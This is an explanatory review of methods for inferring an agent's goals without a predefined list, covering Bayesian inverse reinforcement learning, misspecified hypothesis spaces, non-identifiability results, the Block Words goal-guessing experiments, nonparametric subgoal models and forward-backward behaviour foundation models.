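# Inferring an agent's goals without a list of candidate goals

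## What it takes to infer a goal that is on no list

Goal inference is the task of using a record of an agent's actions to work out what it is trying to bring about. The agent can be anything that picks actions in the situations it encounters, such as a person crossing a kitchen, a driver joining a motorway, a robot or a language model. Psychologists study goal inference because people constantly infer each other's goals, while engineers study it because writing down every goal a machine should have is laborious and easy to get wrong.

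In most methods, a designer lists the goals the agent might have, and a program finds the one that best fits the agent's behaviour. If the list omits the right goal, the program picks another, sometimes with high confidence. Other methods must generate the candidates themselves, which makes the search harder. They also need a criterion for when a good fit is enough evidence that the agent has that goal.

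### Policies, rewards and the inverse problem

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each moment the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the resulting record of states and actions. A reward function gives each state or outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent wants it. Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well from then on.

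Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns a policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car that has to merge into heavy traffic. A designer could write a reward by hand, such as +1 for an action that brings the speeds of two cars closer together and −1 for the opposite. But this leaves out the gap to the car behind, and the designer would have to tune the rest by trial and error. Inverse methods instead estimate what drivers care about from recordings of their driving. A reward function also transfers to new conditions better than a policy does, since a small change to the road can make a learned policy useless while the driver still wants the same things.

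In the best-known early success that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded manoeuvres and used them to train a machine to fly the same way. The reward in such work is often a weighted sum, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … , where each φ measures one feature and each w is a weight to estimate. This allows infinitely many goals without listing them, but only goals that depend on the features somebody chose. If the pilot had cared about a twenty-fifth feature, no weighting could have expressed that goal.

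### Bayes' rule and the noisy chooser

Most of the field weighs goals by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the observed steps would be if the agent had that goal. The last term, the prior, is how plausible the goal was before anyone watched the agent. To get a goal's probability, one multiplies its likelihood by its prior and divides the result by the sum of these products over the hypothesis space, which is the set of goals the method can express. A goal outside that set has a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

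The likelihood needs an assumption about how agents act on their goals. Perfect rationality is too strict, because a single clumsy step would then rule out the true goal. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action a | state s, goal g) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,a′))

Here Q(s,a) is the value of the action under goal g, the sum runs over all the actions open to the agent, and β measures how reliably the agent picks good ones. Suppose the agent has four possible moves, one worth 1 and the others worth 0. At β = 0 it chooses at random and takes the good move 25% of the time. It takes the good move 48% of the time at β = 1 and 90% at β = 3.3, and as β grows without limit it becomes perfectly rational.

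The sum at the bottom of that formula is taken over another list, the options the agent had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong set of options often did no harm, but in the worst cases it pushed the inferred reward towards the opposite of the true one.

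Bayes' rule can test goal hypotheses but can't propose them, so a method without a list also needs a generator. The generator can propose a goal as a vector, such as a set of feature weights or a point in a space that a neural network has learned; as a skill, meaning a recurring pattern of behaviour that a method has discovered and nobody has named; as a program that computes a reward; or as a sentence, such as "the agent wants water". The form determines which goals the generator can propose. A vector can only recombine its existing dimensions, while a sentence can express almost any goal, but someone still has to work out what behaviour it predicts.

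### When the true goal is missing

An agent crosses a kitchen with four possible moves at each step. The list of candidate goals contains tea and coffee, with equal priors, but the agent wants water. Each step it takes has probability 0.3 if the goal is tea, 0.2 if it is coffee and 0.9 if it is water.

| Goal | Probability of one step | Probability of five steps | Belief with tea and coffee listed | Belief with water added |
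|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.3 | 0.0024 | 88% | 0.4% |
| Coffee | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 12% | 0.05% |
| Water | 0.9 | 0.59 | none | 99.5% |

The probability of tea is 88% after five steps and 98% after ten. More evidence makes the error worse because the division in Bayes' rule compares tea only with coffee. Tea can therefore look certain even when it fits the evidence very poorly, as long as coffee fits it worse.

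Measuring how well a goal fits in absolute terms requires a baseline, since any long sequence of steps is improbable, even under the right goal. A natural baseline is an agent that moves at random, which would take each step with probability 0.25 and all five with probability 0.00098. The five steps are two and a half times as probable as that if the goal is tea, and about six hundred times as probable if it is water. An observer who made the comparison could see that tea explains the steps barely better than random movement, and could begin to suspect that the list is missing the right goal.

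### A robot arm that discounts what it cannot explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues at Berkeley built this suspicion into a robot in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). They start with a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot's list of features includes height above the table but not distance from people. Her push happens to lower the arm a little, so a robot using an ordinary learning rule infers that she wants it nearer the table and keeps the arm low for the rest of the task.

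They estimated β from each push instead of treating it as a fixed constant. The program measures how a push changed the listed features, then computes the gentlest push that would have produced the same change. If the person wanted the arm lower, she would have pressed more or less straight down. A push that went mostly sideways used a lot of effort for a small drop, so it looks irrational as an attempt to lower the arm. The estimate is β̂ = k / 2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), where u is the actual push, u* the gentlest equivalent and k the number of dimensions a push has. Wasted effort makes the denominator large and β̂ small. The robot then uses β̂ to scale its learning, so the weights change in full when a listed feature explains the push well and hardly at all when none does.

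The group first tested the estimate without any learning. Twelve people each corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup, and the researchers told them which feature to correct: the distance to the table, the distance to the person or the angle of the cup. The researchers then ran the inference on the same recordings with different features deleted from the robot's list, so that the listed features could explain a given push in some runs but not in others. β̂ was significantly higher when the relevant feature was on the list (p = 0.0017) and was near zero when it was not. Pushes that the listed features could not explain still changed those features by a fair amount, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned something false from them.

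Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study, again with twelve people. It compared fixed β with estimated β, both when people corrected a feature on the list and when they corrected one off it. The cup travelled too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. The researchers measured regret, the gap between the features of the path the arm took and those of the path it should have taken. Estimating β gave significantly lower regret when the feature was off the list (p = 0.001). When it was on the list, the caution of estimating β made no measurable difference to regret (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with estimated β, but saw no difference in how well the robot finished the task or understood what they wanted.

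Two years later the group extended the idea to whole demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). The robot kept a joint belief over goals and β. The goals were 19 weightings of three features (efficiency, closeness to the table, distance from a laptop), each paired with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm by hand from a shelf to a table. When they were told to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature described, the belief spread out over all the goals and settled on the lowest values of β, at which point a robot can stop and ask.

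The method broke down when the researchers changed where the person started. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred, with high confidence, that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell again when it used all twelve demonstrations. So the check detects a missing goal only when the behaviour differs from what any listed goal would produce, and a few demonstrations may not show that difference. A low β may also mean that the Boltzmann model itself describes the person badly, and the method cannot distinguish this from a gap in the list.

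These were small studies of one household task with a handful of hand-made features. They show that a system can detect a bad list with little overhead, but their methods do not supply the missing goal. The robot learns less from a push it cannot explain, and it does not find out why the person pushed. Some later systems fill this gap by having a language model propose the missing feature.

### Why a larger space does not settle the matter

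One option is to make the hypothesis space large enough to include every possible goal. But Bobu and colleagues point out that in a very expressive space, some hypothesis may always fit the data, so there would be no poor fit to warn that the inferred goal is wrong. Only more data, and more varied data, can expose the error.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, and it always includes the function that gives zero everywhere, because under that function every action is equally good. The behaviour therefore does not single out one reward, a problem researchers call non-identifiability.

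Some of the ambiguity about an agent's goal is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the agent's preferences. Better experiments can resolve some of the ambiguity. An agent that walks to the sink may want water, a clean glass or the view from the window above, and an observer who moves the glasses to another room will soon learn more. The noise assumption also helps. Under Boltzmann rationality, an agent with zero reward moves at random, so in the kitchen example water is favored over the zero function by about six hundred to one. But that result depends entirely on the observer's assumption about how goals produce actions.

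Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's skills and biases. The observer knows the agent's policy π exactly, in every state, and wants to recover R and p. Any pair with p(R) = π fits. Every reward function is part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its input and always outputs π. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, since the observer already knows what it would do in all of them.

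Scientists usually escape this sort of bind by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and construct three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs π regardless.
- The agent wants only to do what π prescribes (reward 1 for that action, 0 for any other), and its planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward.
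- The agent has the negative of that reward, and its planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

Running p on R produces π for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd pair can be written as that program plus a few extra lines, so its length is within a small constant of that of the simplest pair that fits.

A fourth, more troubling construction starts from the sensible explanation, that the kitchen agent wants water and plans fairly well. It flips the sign of the reward and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is identical. On this account, the agent hates water and is systematically bad at avoiding it. The extra program length is trivial, so we can't use simplicity to choose between a goal and its exact opposite.

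Their poker example shows this in a more ordinary setting. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely hand, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and call because the odds favor her. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives in this situation, yet the same call fits both. An observer could distinguish them by examining how she reached the decision, provided the observer can tell what the parts of her reasoning represent.

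The constructions hold in any reasonable programming language, though one could rig a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Counting running time as well as length does not help, and neither does limiting the complexity of the reward alone or the planner alone, since each absurd pair has one trivial half. The claim that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They point out that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, down to why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that people differ widely over what counts as irrational. This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest description of the behaviour, which might itself include something much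 like real goals and real biases. This objection does not apply to the sign flip, which adds only two minus signs to the sensible pair.

### What modest assumptions buy

Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility that the task can be done. People judge one another's goals and failings all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. The hope is that a few such assumptions about the planner would be enough, with the rest learned from data.

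In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an observer can learn an agent's biases from data. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Nobody would infer that the student wanted to miss it, but an observer who allows only for random noise cannot represent a habit of underestimating. They therefore had a neural network learn the planner from data, under two assumptions. The first is that the agent plans the same way across similar tasks. The second is that either the observer knows the true reward for some of the tasks or the agent is close to optimal. The first assumption is not enough alone, because the sign-flipped explanation also satisfies it.

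The test used simulated agents in small grid worlds with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some agents planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, each with and without random noise. The score is how much of the available reward a planner can collect using the inferred reward function.

| Treatment of the planner | Average share of maximum reward |
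|---|---|
| Assume it is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Learn it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start it near optimal, then learn it jointly with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Learn it jointly with the rewards from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. Shah and colleagues also checked how well each method predicted an agent's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. For the optimal agent, learning from scratch was right 72.4% of the time, better than any other method, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. Yet learning from scratch had recovered almost nothing about what the agent wanted, so accurate predictions, even in new surroundings, are weak evidence that a method has found the goal.

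Learning the planner also introduced error, because the network only approximates planning. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the optimal agent rose from about 87% to 98.1%. But the exact planner scored 8.7% on an agent whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise, so an exact planner with a wrong assumption about the agent can do far worse than an approximate one with a looser assumption. These results come from simulations with biases the researchers programmed, and real people may not plan in one consistent way across tasks.

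Later theory gives little reason to expect the assumptions to become unnecessary. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and analyses how wrong they can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions for this in several popular models, and holds that ambiguity and misspecification will never disappear entirely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

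## Guessing a word from a growing tower of blocks

In a task called Block Words, an agent moves lettered blocks to build a tower that spells an English word from top to bottom. An observer watches the moves and tries to name the word before the tower is finished. A computer can list every possible word, so researchers can use the task to compare a method that generates its own candidates with one that checks every word.

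In an earlier version of this task, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the observer a list of five candidate words. They acknowledged in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that their method handled only finite sets of goals. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. Their observers knew only that the word had three to eight letters and could be spelled with the blocks on the table. Each round had 9 to 11 blocks, which left between 145 and 807 possible words.

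### Inverse planning and its cost

To judge whether a word explains a move, an observer has to know how an agent who wanted that word would have moved. Inverse planning runs a planner for each candidate goal and compares the simulated behaviour with the real one. Here the planner estimates how many more moves the agent would need to reach the goal after each possible action, and a Boltzmann rule makes actions on shorter routes more probable. The planner searches only up to a fixed budget, on the assumption that real agents don't plan perfectly.

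Suppose the agent has just put i on top of n and k. The tower now reads "ink", a p stands alone on the table, and "pink" is a good guess. It is two moves away, counting lifting a block and setting it down as one move each. But the agent lifts a t and sets it on the p. Lifting the t instead of the p makes the shortest route to "pink" four moves instead of two. Setting the t on the p instead of the table makes the remaining route, including that move, five moves instead of three. Each choice therefore wastes two moves. With β at 1, the value that best fitted people's answers in the study, this makes each choice about a seventh as probable as the best one if the goal is "pink". Together, the two choices are about one fifty-fifth as probable as the best ones, so "pink" is now a poor explanation.

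Doing this for every word is exact inference, which takes O(GBT) steps, where G is the number of goals, B the maximum number of search steps the planner can take for each move and T the number of moves. With 800 words, 100 search steps per move and 12 moves, that comes to 960,000 steps. The number of steps is proportional to G, but G can grow exponentially with the number of blocks. On the researchers' laptop, exact inference took 7.3 seconds for each observed move. It would be impossible in a kitchen, where nobody can list all the goals.

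### Completing a partial word

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people avoid this computation because they know which subgoals tend to go together. Someone who sees a boiled kettle thinks of tea without searching through everything a person might do in a kitchen. In Block Words, the subgoals are partial words, and the generator is an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts a letter from the few letters next to it. The researchers fitted it to English word frequencies. Producing a completion takes about the same time regardless of how many words there are.

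The generator also has to choose which partial word to complete. It starts with the tower that the last move built, if its letters look enough like part of a word. If they don't, the agent may have moved the block to reach one underneath, so the generator tries to build a word with that one. If this fails, it picks a tower at random, favouring those that look like parts of words.

On its own, this generator would keep suggesting "pink", because the n-gram model has no information about wasted moves. After the t lands on the p, the letters "tp" don't look like part of a likely word, so the generator may well return to "ink", and p is still a natural letter to put in front of it.

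### One round of the filter

The full method, open-ended SIPS (for Sequential Inverse Plan Search), combines the generator with the planner in a sequential Monte Carlo algorithm, also known as a particle filter. Such an algorithm keeps a small set of weighted guesses, called particles, and updates them as observations arrive. After each move of the agent, it goes through five steps:

1. The n-gram model proposes N new words.
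2. For each new word, the planner simulates how an agent with that goal would have acted from the first move to the latest.
3. Each new word receives a weight P/Q, where P measures how well the word accounts for everything seen so far and Q is the probability that the generator would propose it.
4. Each word kept from earlier rounds has its weight multiplied by the probability of the latest move under that goal.
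5. The algorithm draws N particles from the whole collection, favouring high weights, and merges any duplicates.

"Pink" enters at step 1 when the i goes onto the n, and it stays because the moves so far lead straight to it. When the t goes onto the p, step 4 cuts the weight of "pink" and step 5 will probably drop it. The generator can propose "pink" again in the next round, but step 2 checks each new proposal against the whole record, so the moves that would be wasted in spelling "pink" still count against it. Likewise, a word first proposed late gets full credit for the earlier moves it would have explained.

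### Why the weights divide by Q

P is the word's prior times its likelihood over all the moves so far. Weighting each particle by P alone would favor words that the generator proposes often, because they appear in the set many times. Dividing by Q corrects for this. The table shows 100 proposals in an invented round with three possible words.

| Word | P | Q | Times proposed | Weight each time | Total weight | Filter's belief | Correct belief |
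|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink | 0.02 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.025 | 2 | 25% | 10% |
| sink | 0.06 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 75% | 30% |
| skit | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0% | 60% |

The generator proposes "pink" four times as often as "sink", but the filter still ends up favouring "sink" by three to one, which is the ratio of their P values. "Skit" explains the moves best, but the generator never adds it to the set, so there is no weight to correct. This is the same error as in the tea-and-coffee example, except that here the generator, rather than a designer, made the short list.

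Owen's (2018) lecture *Monte Carlo* gives the general condition for rescaled weights like these, which is that Q must be above zero wherever P is. Even then, *Optimality in importance sampling* (LLorente and Martino, 2025) explains that rescaling the weights to add up to one biases the estimate. The bias disappears only as the number of samples grows, and a filter with two particles is far from that limit.

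A Q that is tiny but not zero also causes trouble. A word with a 1% chance of being proposed has about a 21% chance of turning up at least once in twelve rounds of two proposals. When it does appear, it can carry much of the total weight. Owen describes a simulation of delays in a software project in which one sample out of 10,000 carried 43% of the total weight. A standard remedy is to take a fixed share of the samples, perhaps a tenth, from a broad reference distribution. In Block Words this could mean drawing one proposal in ten from the whole dictionary, whatever the towers look like. That is easy with a dictionary, but there is no comparable list of human goals.

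One round of the experiment shows the effect of a small Q. The word was "chump", but the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Exact inference gave "chump" a noticeable probability by the tenth move. The filter with two particles largely missed it until the twelfth and final move, as did most people. "Chump" has a low prior under exact inference too, but exact inference considers it from the start and can raise its probability as soon as the moves support it.

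### What people guessed

To find out whether people work like this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed animations of 16 scenarios to 100 people in the United States. Each person saw eight, so 50 people saw each scenario. The animation paused at intervals so that participants could type in as many guesses as they liked and delete those they no longer believed. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, which discouraged long lists. The researchers gave each of a person's n guesses a probability of 1/n.

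They built four scenarios for each of four conditions. In the "bottom-up friendly" scenarios, the agent stacked letters more or less in order, and completing a partial word was enough to guess the goal. In "irrational alternatives", as in the "pink" example, some natural completions no longer fitted the moves. The "garden paths" scenarios began with moves that suggested one word but turned out to be preparation for another. The "uncommon words" scenarios had goals such as "wizard" and "banish".

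The main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the probability shared by two sets of guesses divided by the total probability covered by either. It is 1 for identical guesses and 0 for guesses with nothing in common. Open-ended SIPS scored 0.33 to 0.36 against the human answers, depending on the number of particles, with the best match at two particles. Exact inference scored 0.31, and the generator alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other, so even the best model fell well short of the agreement among people.

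These gaps are small, and the researchers had tuned the model's settings on the same human answers. The filter still beat the generator alone at almost every setting they tried, so tuning does not explain the whole difference. But the ranking depends partly on the measure. By total variation distance, another way to compare probabilities, the filter has almost no advantage over the generator alone with more than two particles.

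The scenarios built to require inverse planning give better evidence that people use it. In one, the word was "stake", and on the tenth move the agent put an m on an f. That makes little sense for someone spelling "make" or "fake", and people's guesses shifted towards "take", as did those of exact inference and the filter. The guesses of the generator used by itself did not, and at that point their IoU with the human guesses was 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the filter.

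Accuracy is the average probability given to the true word. The ranges in the table, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, cover runs with 2 to 50 particles.

| Condition | People | Exact inference | Open-ended SIPS | Generator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up friendly | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16–0.19 | 0.13–0.15 |
| Irrational alternatives | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17–0.23 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Garden paths | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12–0.15 | 0.14–0.15 |
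| Uncommon words | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.10–0.12 |
| All scenarios | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.13–0.14 |

An approximation can beat the exact calculation here because exact inference is optimal only on average over goals drawn from its own prior, and the researchers designed these 16 scenarios by hand. Methods also score higher on this measure when they concentrate probability on a few words, which a filter with few particles does automatically. Small differences mean little, because the paper gives the two-particle filter an accuracy of 0.153 in one place and 0.177 in another for what appear to be the same settings.

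The difference in computing time is much larger. The filter took 0.08 seconds per move with two particles and 0.95 seconds with fifty, compared with 7.3 seconds for exact inference. The generator alone took at most 0.003 seconds. Extra particles hardly changed average accuracy but made the results far more consistent from run to run.

The researchers also tried a cruder generator that completed any tower on the table, regardless of the last move. Its accuracy was about 0.07 alone, 0.12 inside the filter with two particles, and 0.16 with fifty, close to the better generator's 0.18. Testing can largely make up for a poor generator, provided it sometimes proposes the right word.

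### Garden paths

A garden-path sentence is one whose opening words lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. In the Block Words version, an agent spelling "mother" first built towers that suggested "tom", "atom" and "custom". By the eighth move the agent had begun to build something else, but people and the two-particle filter still gave "atom" and "custom" a high weight. The generator alone had already switched to "her" and "other", because it keeps no earlier guesses and responds mainly to the latest tower.

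The filter has this stickiness because its set of guesses is so small. Two early guesses that fit the moves well can fill both places, and a better word must be proposed and then selected in the draw to replace one. With more particles, the filter mostly avoids the error because every round brings in many new candidates. People stuck to their early guesses even more than the filter did, much as auditors of language models can fixate on an early hypothesis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may look for new hypotheses only some of the time. The study may also understate how much people stick to their guesses, because the researchers excluded 139 of the 800 responses for adding guesses without ever removing any. They assumed these participants hadn't followed the instructions, but some may have still believed their first guesses.

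The small set explains only part of the error. The researchers expected exact inference to avoid garden paths, but at the eighth move of "mother" it still had "tom", "atom" and "custom" among its five most likely words. Across the garden-path scenarios it was the least accurate of the models, while the forgetful generator did about as well as the filter. Four scenarios are weak evidence about which method is best, but the results suggest that some of the error came from misleading moves, which would fool even an observer who had considered every word.

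### Beyond the dictionary

English words of three to eight letters form a finite list, and the exact method could check all the valid ones in a few seconds. So the experiment shows that a generator can search a large list with little computation, but not that it can find a goal nobody had thought to include. The generator and the prior were built from the same word frequencies, so the generator was already fitted to the words it needed. The planner was given the complete rules of the block world and every move. The agent was always spelling a word, and the filter would have returned words even if the agent had been sorting the blocks by colour.

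Later systems for robots replace the n-gram model with a language model, which can propose goals outside any dictionary. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a language model proposes goals such as "open the oven". The program queries the model repeatedly and stops when estimated coverage reaches 95%. The estimate is 1 − f/n, where n is the number of proposals so far and f is the number of goals that have come up only once. If 40 proposals include two such goals, the estimate is 95%. But it measures coverage only of the goals the model tends to propose, so it can reach 100% without the person's goal if the model would never propose that goal.

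The robot also starts each goal with a weight equal to its share of the proposals, so the language model's bias toward certain goals carries over into the prior. Block Words, by contrast, divides by Q to remove its generator's bias. As a safeguard, the robot stops helping when the joystick input points away from what every proposed goal would require, and the language model takes this failure into account in its next proposals. This goes further than the robot arm, which only learned less from pushes it could not explain, but it still misses input that happens to suit a wrong goal. In a study with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to the alternatives. Participants finished tasks about as quickly and as often as with the joystick alone, but spent less time steering.

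Asking the person is another way to bring in a missing goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking assistant that combines a person's actions with remarks such as "I want a quick Italian dinner". It asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting. But it measures uncertainty only over the goals it has already proposed, so if it strongly favors one wrong dish, its uncertainty is too low to trigger a question.

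## Goals as points in a learned space

Every goal that the filter proposed in Block Words was an English word, so an observer could see what the agent was supposed to want. A latent goal, by contrast, is an unnamed cluster of moves or vector of numbers learned from data. These methods can add a cluster when the existing ones fit the data poorly, or search a continuous space for the vector that best predicts the agent's actions.

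### A subgoal for every stretch of behaviour

An agent in a kitchen walks to the sink, then to the fridge, then towards the door. No simple reward function explains the whole path, because the agent leaves the same spot in the middle of the room in three different directions. In 2012 Michini and How proposed Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning, which explains each move by a subgoal instead. A subgoal is a reward at a single location, and the agent heads for it with the usual Boltzmann noise. The method assigns every move to a subgoal, and consecutive moves with the same subgoal form a segment of the path.

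"Nonparametric" means that nobody fixes the number of subgoals beforehand. It comes from a Dirichlet process, a prior over ways of sorting data into groups that always leaves some probability for a new group. To sort one move, given the groups of all the others, the method uses the Chinese restaurant rule. The name comes from a picture of customers who prefer the busier tables but sometimes start a new one:

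P(existing subgoal j) = nⱼ / (n + α)

P(new subgoal) = α / (n + α)

Here n is the number of other moves, nⱼ is how many of them belong to subgoal j, and α sets how readily new subgoals appear. Suppose six moves belong to the sink subgoal and three to the fridge subgoal, α is 1, and the tenth move goes towards the door.

| Subgoal | Moves so far | Prior | Probability of this move | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
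| Sink | 6 | 60% | 0.025 | 25% |
| Fridge | 3 | 30% | 0.05 | 25% |
| New | 0 | 10% | 0.3 | 50% |

The 0.3 is an average over all the places where a new subgoal could lie. A program goes through the moves many times, removing each one from its group and drawing its group again, so it can undo early mistakes. Under the prior alone, with α = 1, ten moves have about three subgoals on average, a hundred have about five, and a thousand have seven or eight.

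The number of subgoals is not fixed, but each one must be a location on a known map, and a planner has to compute in advance how an agent would head for every location under consideration. Some goals, such as keeping away from other people, are not locations. A long enough chain of subgoals could imitate the path such a goal produces, and in the extreme case a separate subgoal for every state can reproduce any fixed policy. With so many subgoals, a good fit is poor evidence that the agent had them in mind.

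### Where the restaurant rule fails

Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, traced several of the rule's faults to the fact that it uses only group sizes. An observer who uses the rule to predict the next subgoal gets the same forecast wherever the agent is. In the example, the forecast is 60% for the sink and 30% for the fridge, even if the agent is already reaching for the fridge door.

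For the same reason, the rule cannot distinguish a mistaken step from a change of goal. A stray move during a walk to the sink may get its own subgoal, even though the moves before and after it both head toward the sink. The method can also assign two moves from the same spot to different subgoals. This suits an agent whose intentions change, but not one with a fixed strategy, which has no reason to act differently when it returns to that spot.

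Michini and colleagues later added a step that orders the subgoals after inference. This step requires a measure of distance between states, which is hard to design when states are not places. It also works only if the agent reached its subgoals or came close to them, so the usual remedy is to consider only places near the recorded path as possible subgoals. Under this restriction, two recordings of an agent heading for the same door but stopping short of it would need two subgoals instead of one.

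Under the Boltzmann formula, doubling the reward at a subgoal makes the agent look more reliable, even though the task is the same. The formula also favours subgoals that an agent would reach quickly or revisit often. When Šošić and colleagues gave the method a short upward path on a grid, it put high probability on the top border and the corners as well as on the area straight ahead. A smaller problem is that the method needs a record of the agent's actions, and an observer may have seen only where the agent went.

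Their redesign gives linked states the same subgoal, and nearby states are more likely to be linked. A second version links moves that are close in time. Both score an action by its advantage over the alternatives, so rescaling the reward has no effect. On a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across it, both versions divided a path among three subgoals more smoothly than the original method. The inferred position of one subgoal correctly stayed spread over a wide area above the wall, because an agent heading anywhere in that area would have gone round the wall the same way.

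### One network for many rewards

Forward-backward representations, introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021), replace the map of subgoals with a space of vectors and do the planning before any demonstration. A network learns how each of a large family of policies would move through an environment, using recorded states and actions with no rewards attached.

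The central quantity is the successor measure M(s,a,s′), the discounted time an agent will spend in state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. It gives the value of an action under any reward r:

Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′)·r(s′)

The network approximates M with two vectors of length d:

M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′)·ρ(s′)

F describes the future from a state, B describes the ways of reaching one, and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. F does not depend on s′, so when the second formula goes into the first, F comes out of the sum:

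Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z)·E[B(s) r(s)]

The average on the right is a single vector, the reward's z, and it contains everything the network uses about the reward. The network also learns a policy for every z, which takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z. For a new reward, one computes z = E[B(s) r(s)] and runs the policy for that z, with no further learning. If the approximation were exact, each reward's policy would be optimal for that reward.

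Training doesn't need rewards because M has to be consistent with itself. The time an agent will spend in a state equals the time it spends there at the next step plus the discounted time after that. The program draws vectors z at random and adjusts F and B until the two sides of this equation roughly agree.

### From a demonstration to a vector

Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, used such networks to infer a z from behaviour. A behaviour foundation model is a network that learns in advance from broad experience and can then produce many behaviours on request. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) traces the term to their paper.

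Their simplest method rewards each state according to how many times more often it appears in the demonstration than in the training data. The training frequencies cancel in the formula for z, so z is the average of B over the demonstrated states. If a demonstration spends three steps in a state with B = (1,0) and one step in a state with B = (0,1), then z = (0.75, 0.25).

A second method searches for the z whose policy makes the demonstrated actions most probable. It maximizes the likelihood from Bayes' rule without using a prior. The search follows the slope of the likelihood through a continuous space, whereas earlier methods compared candidate goals on a list.

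The researchers tested both methods on 21 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. They gave each method one demonstration by a trained expert and scored it by the share of the expert's reward that the resulting policy collected.

| Method | Average score | Time to produce a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average B over the demonstration | 68.8% | under 5 seconds |
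| Search for the likeliest z | 68.2% | 1 minute |
| Copy the expert's actions, no pretrained network | 30.9% | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| Build a reward and train on it from scratch | 70.0% | 7 hours 3 minutes |

The times exclude pretraining, which has to be done once per environment. Skill vectors from a network trained to keep its skills distinguishable did much worse, at 13% to 30%.

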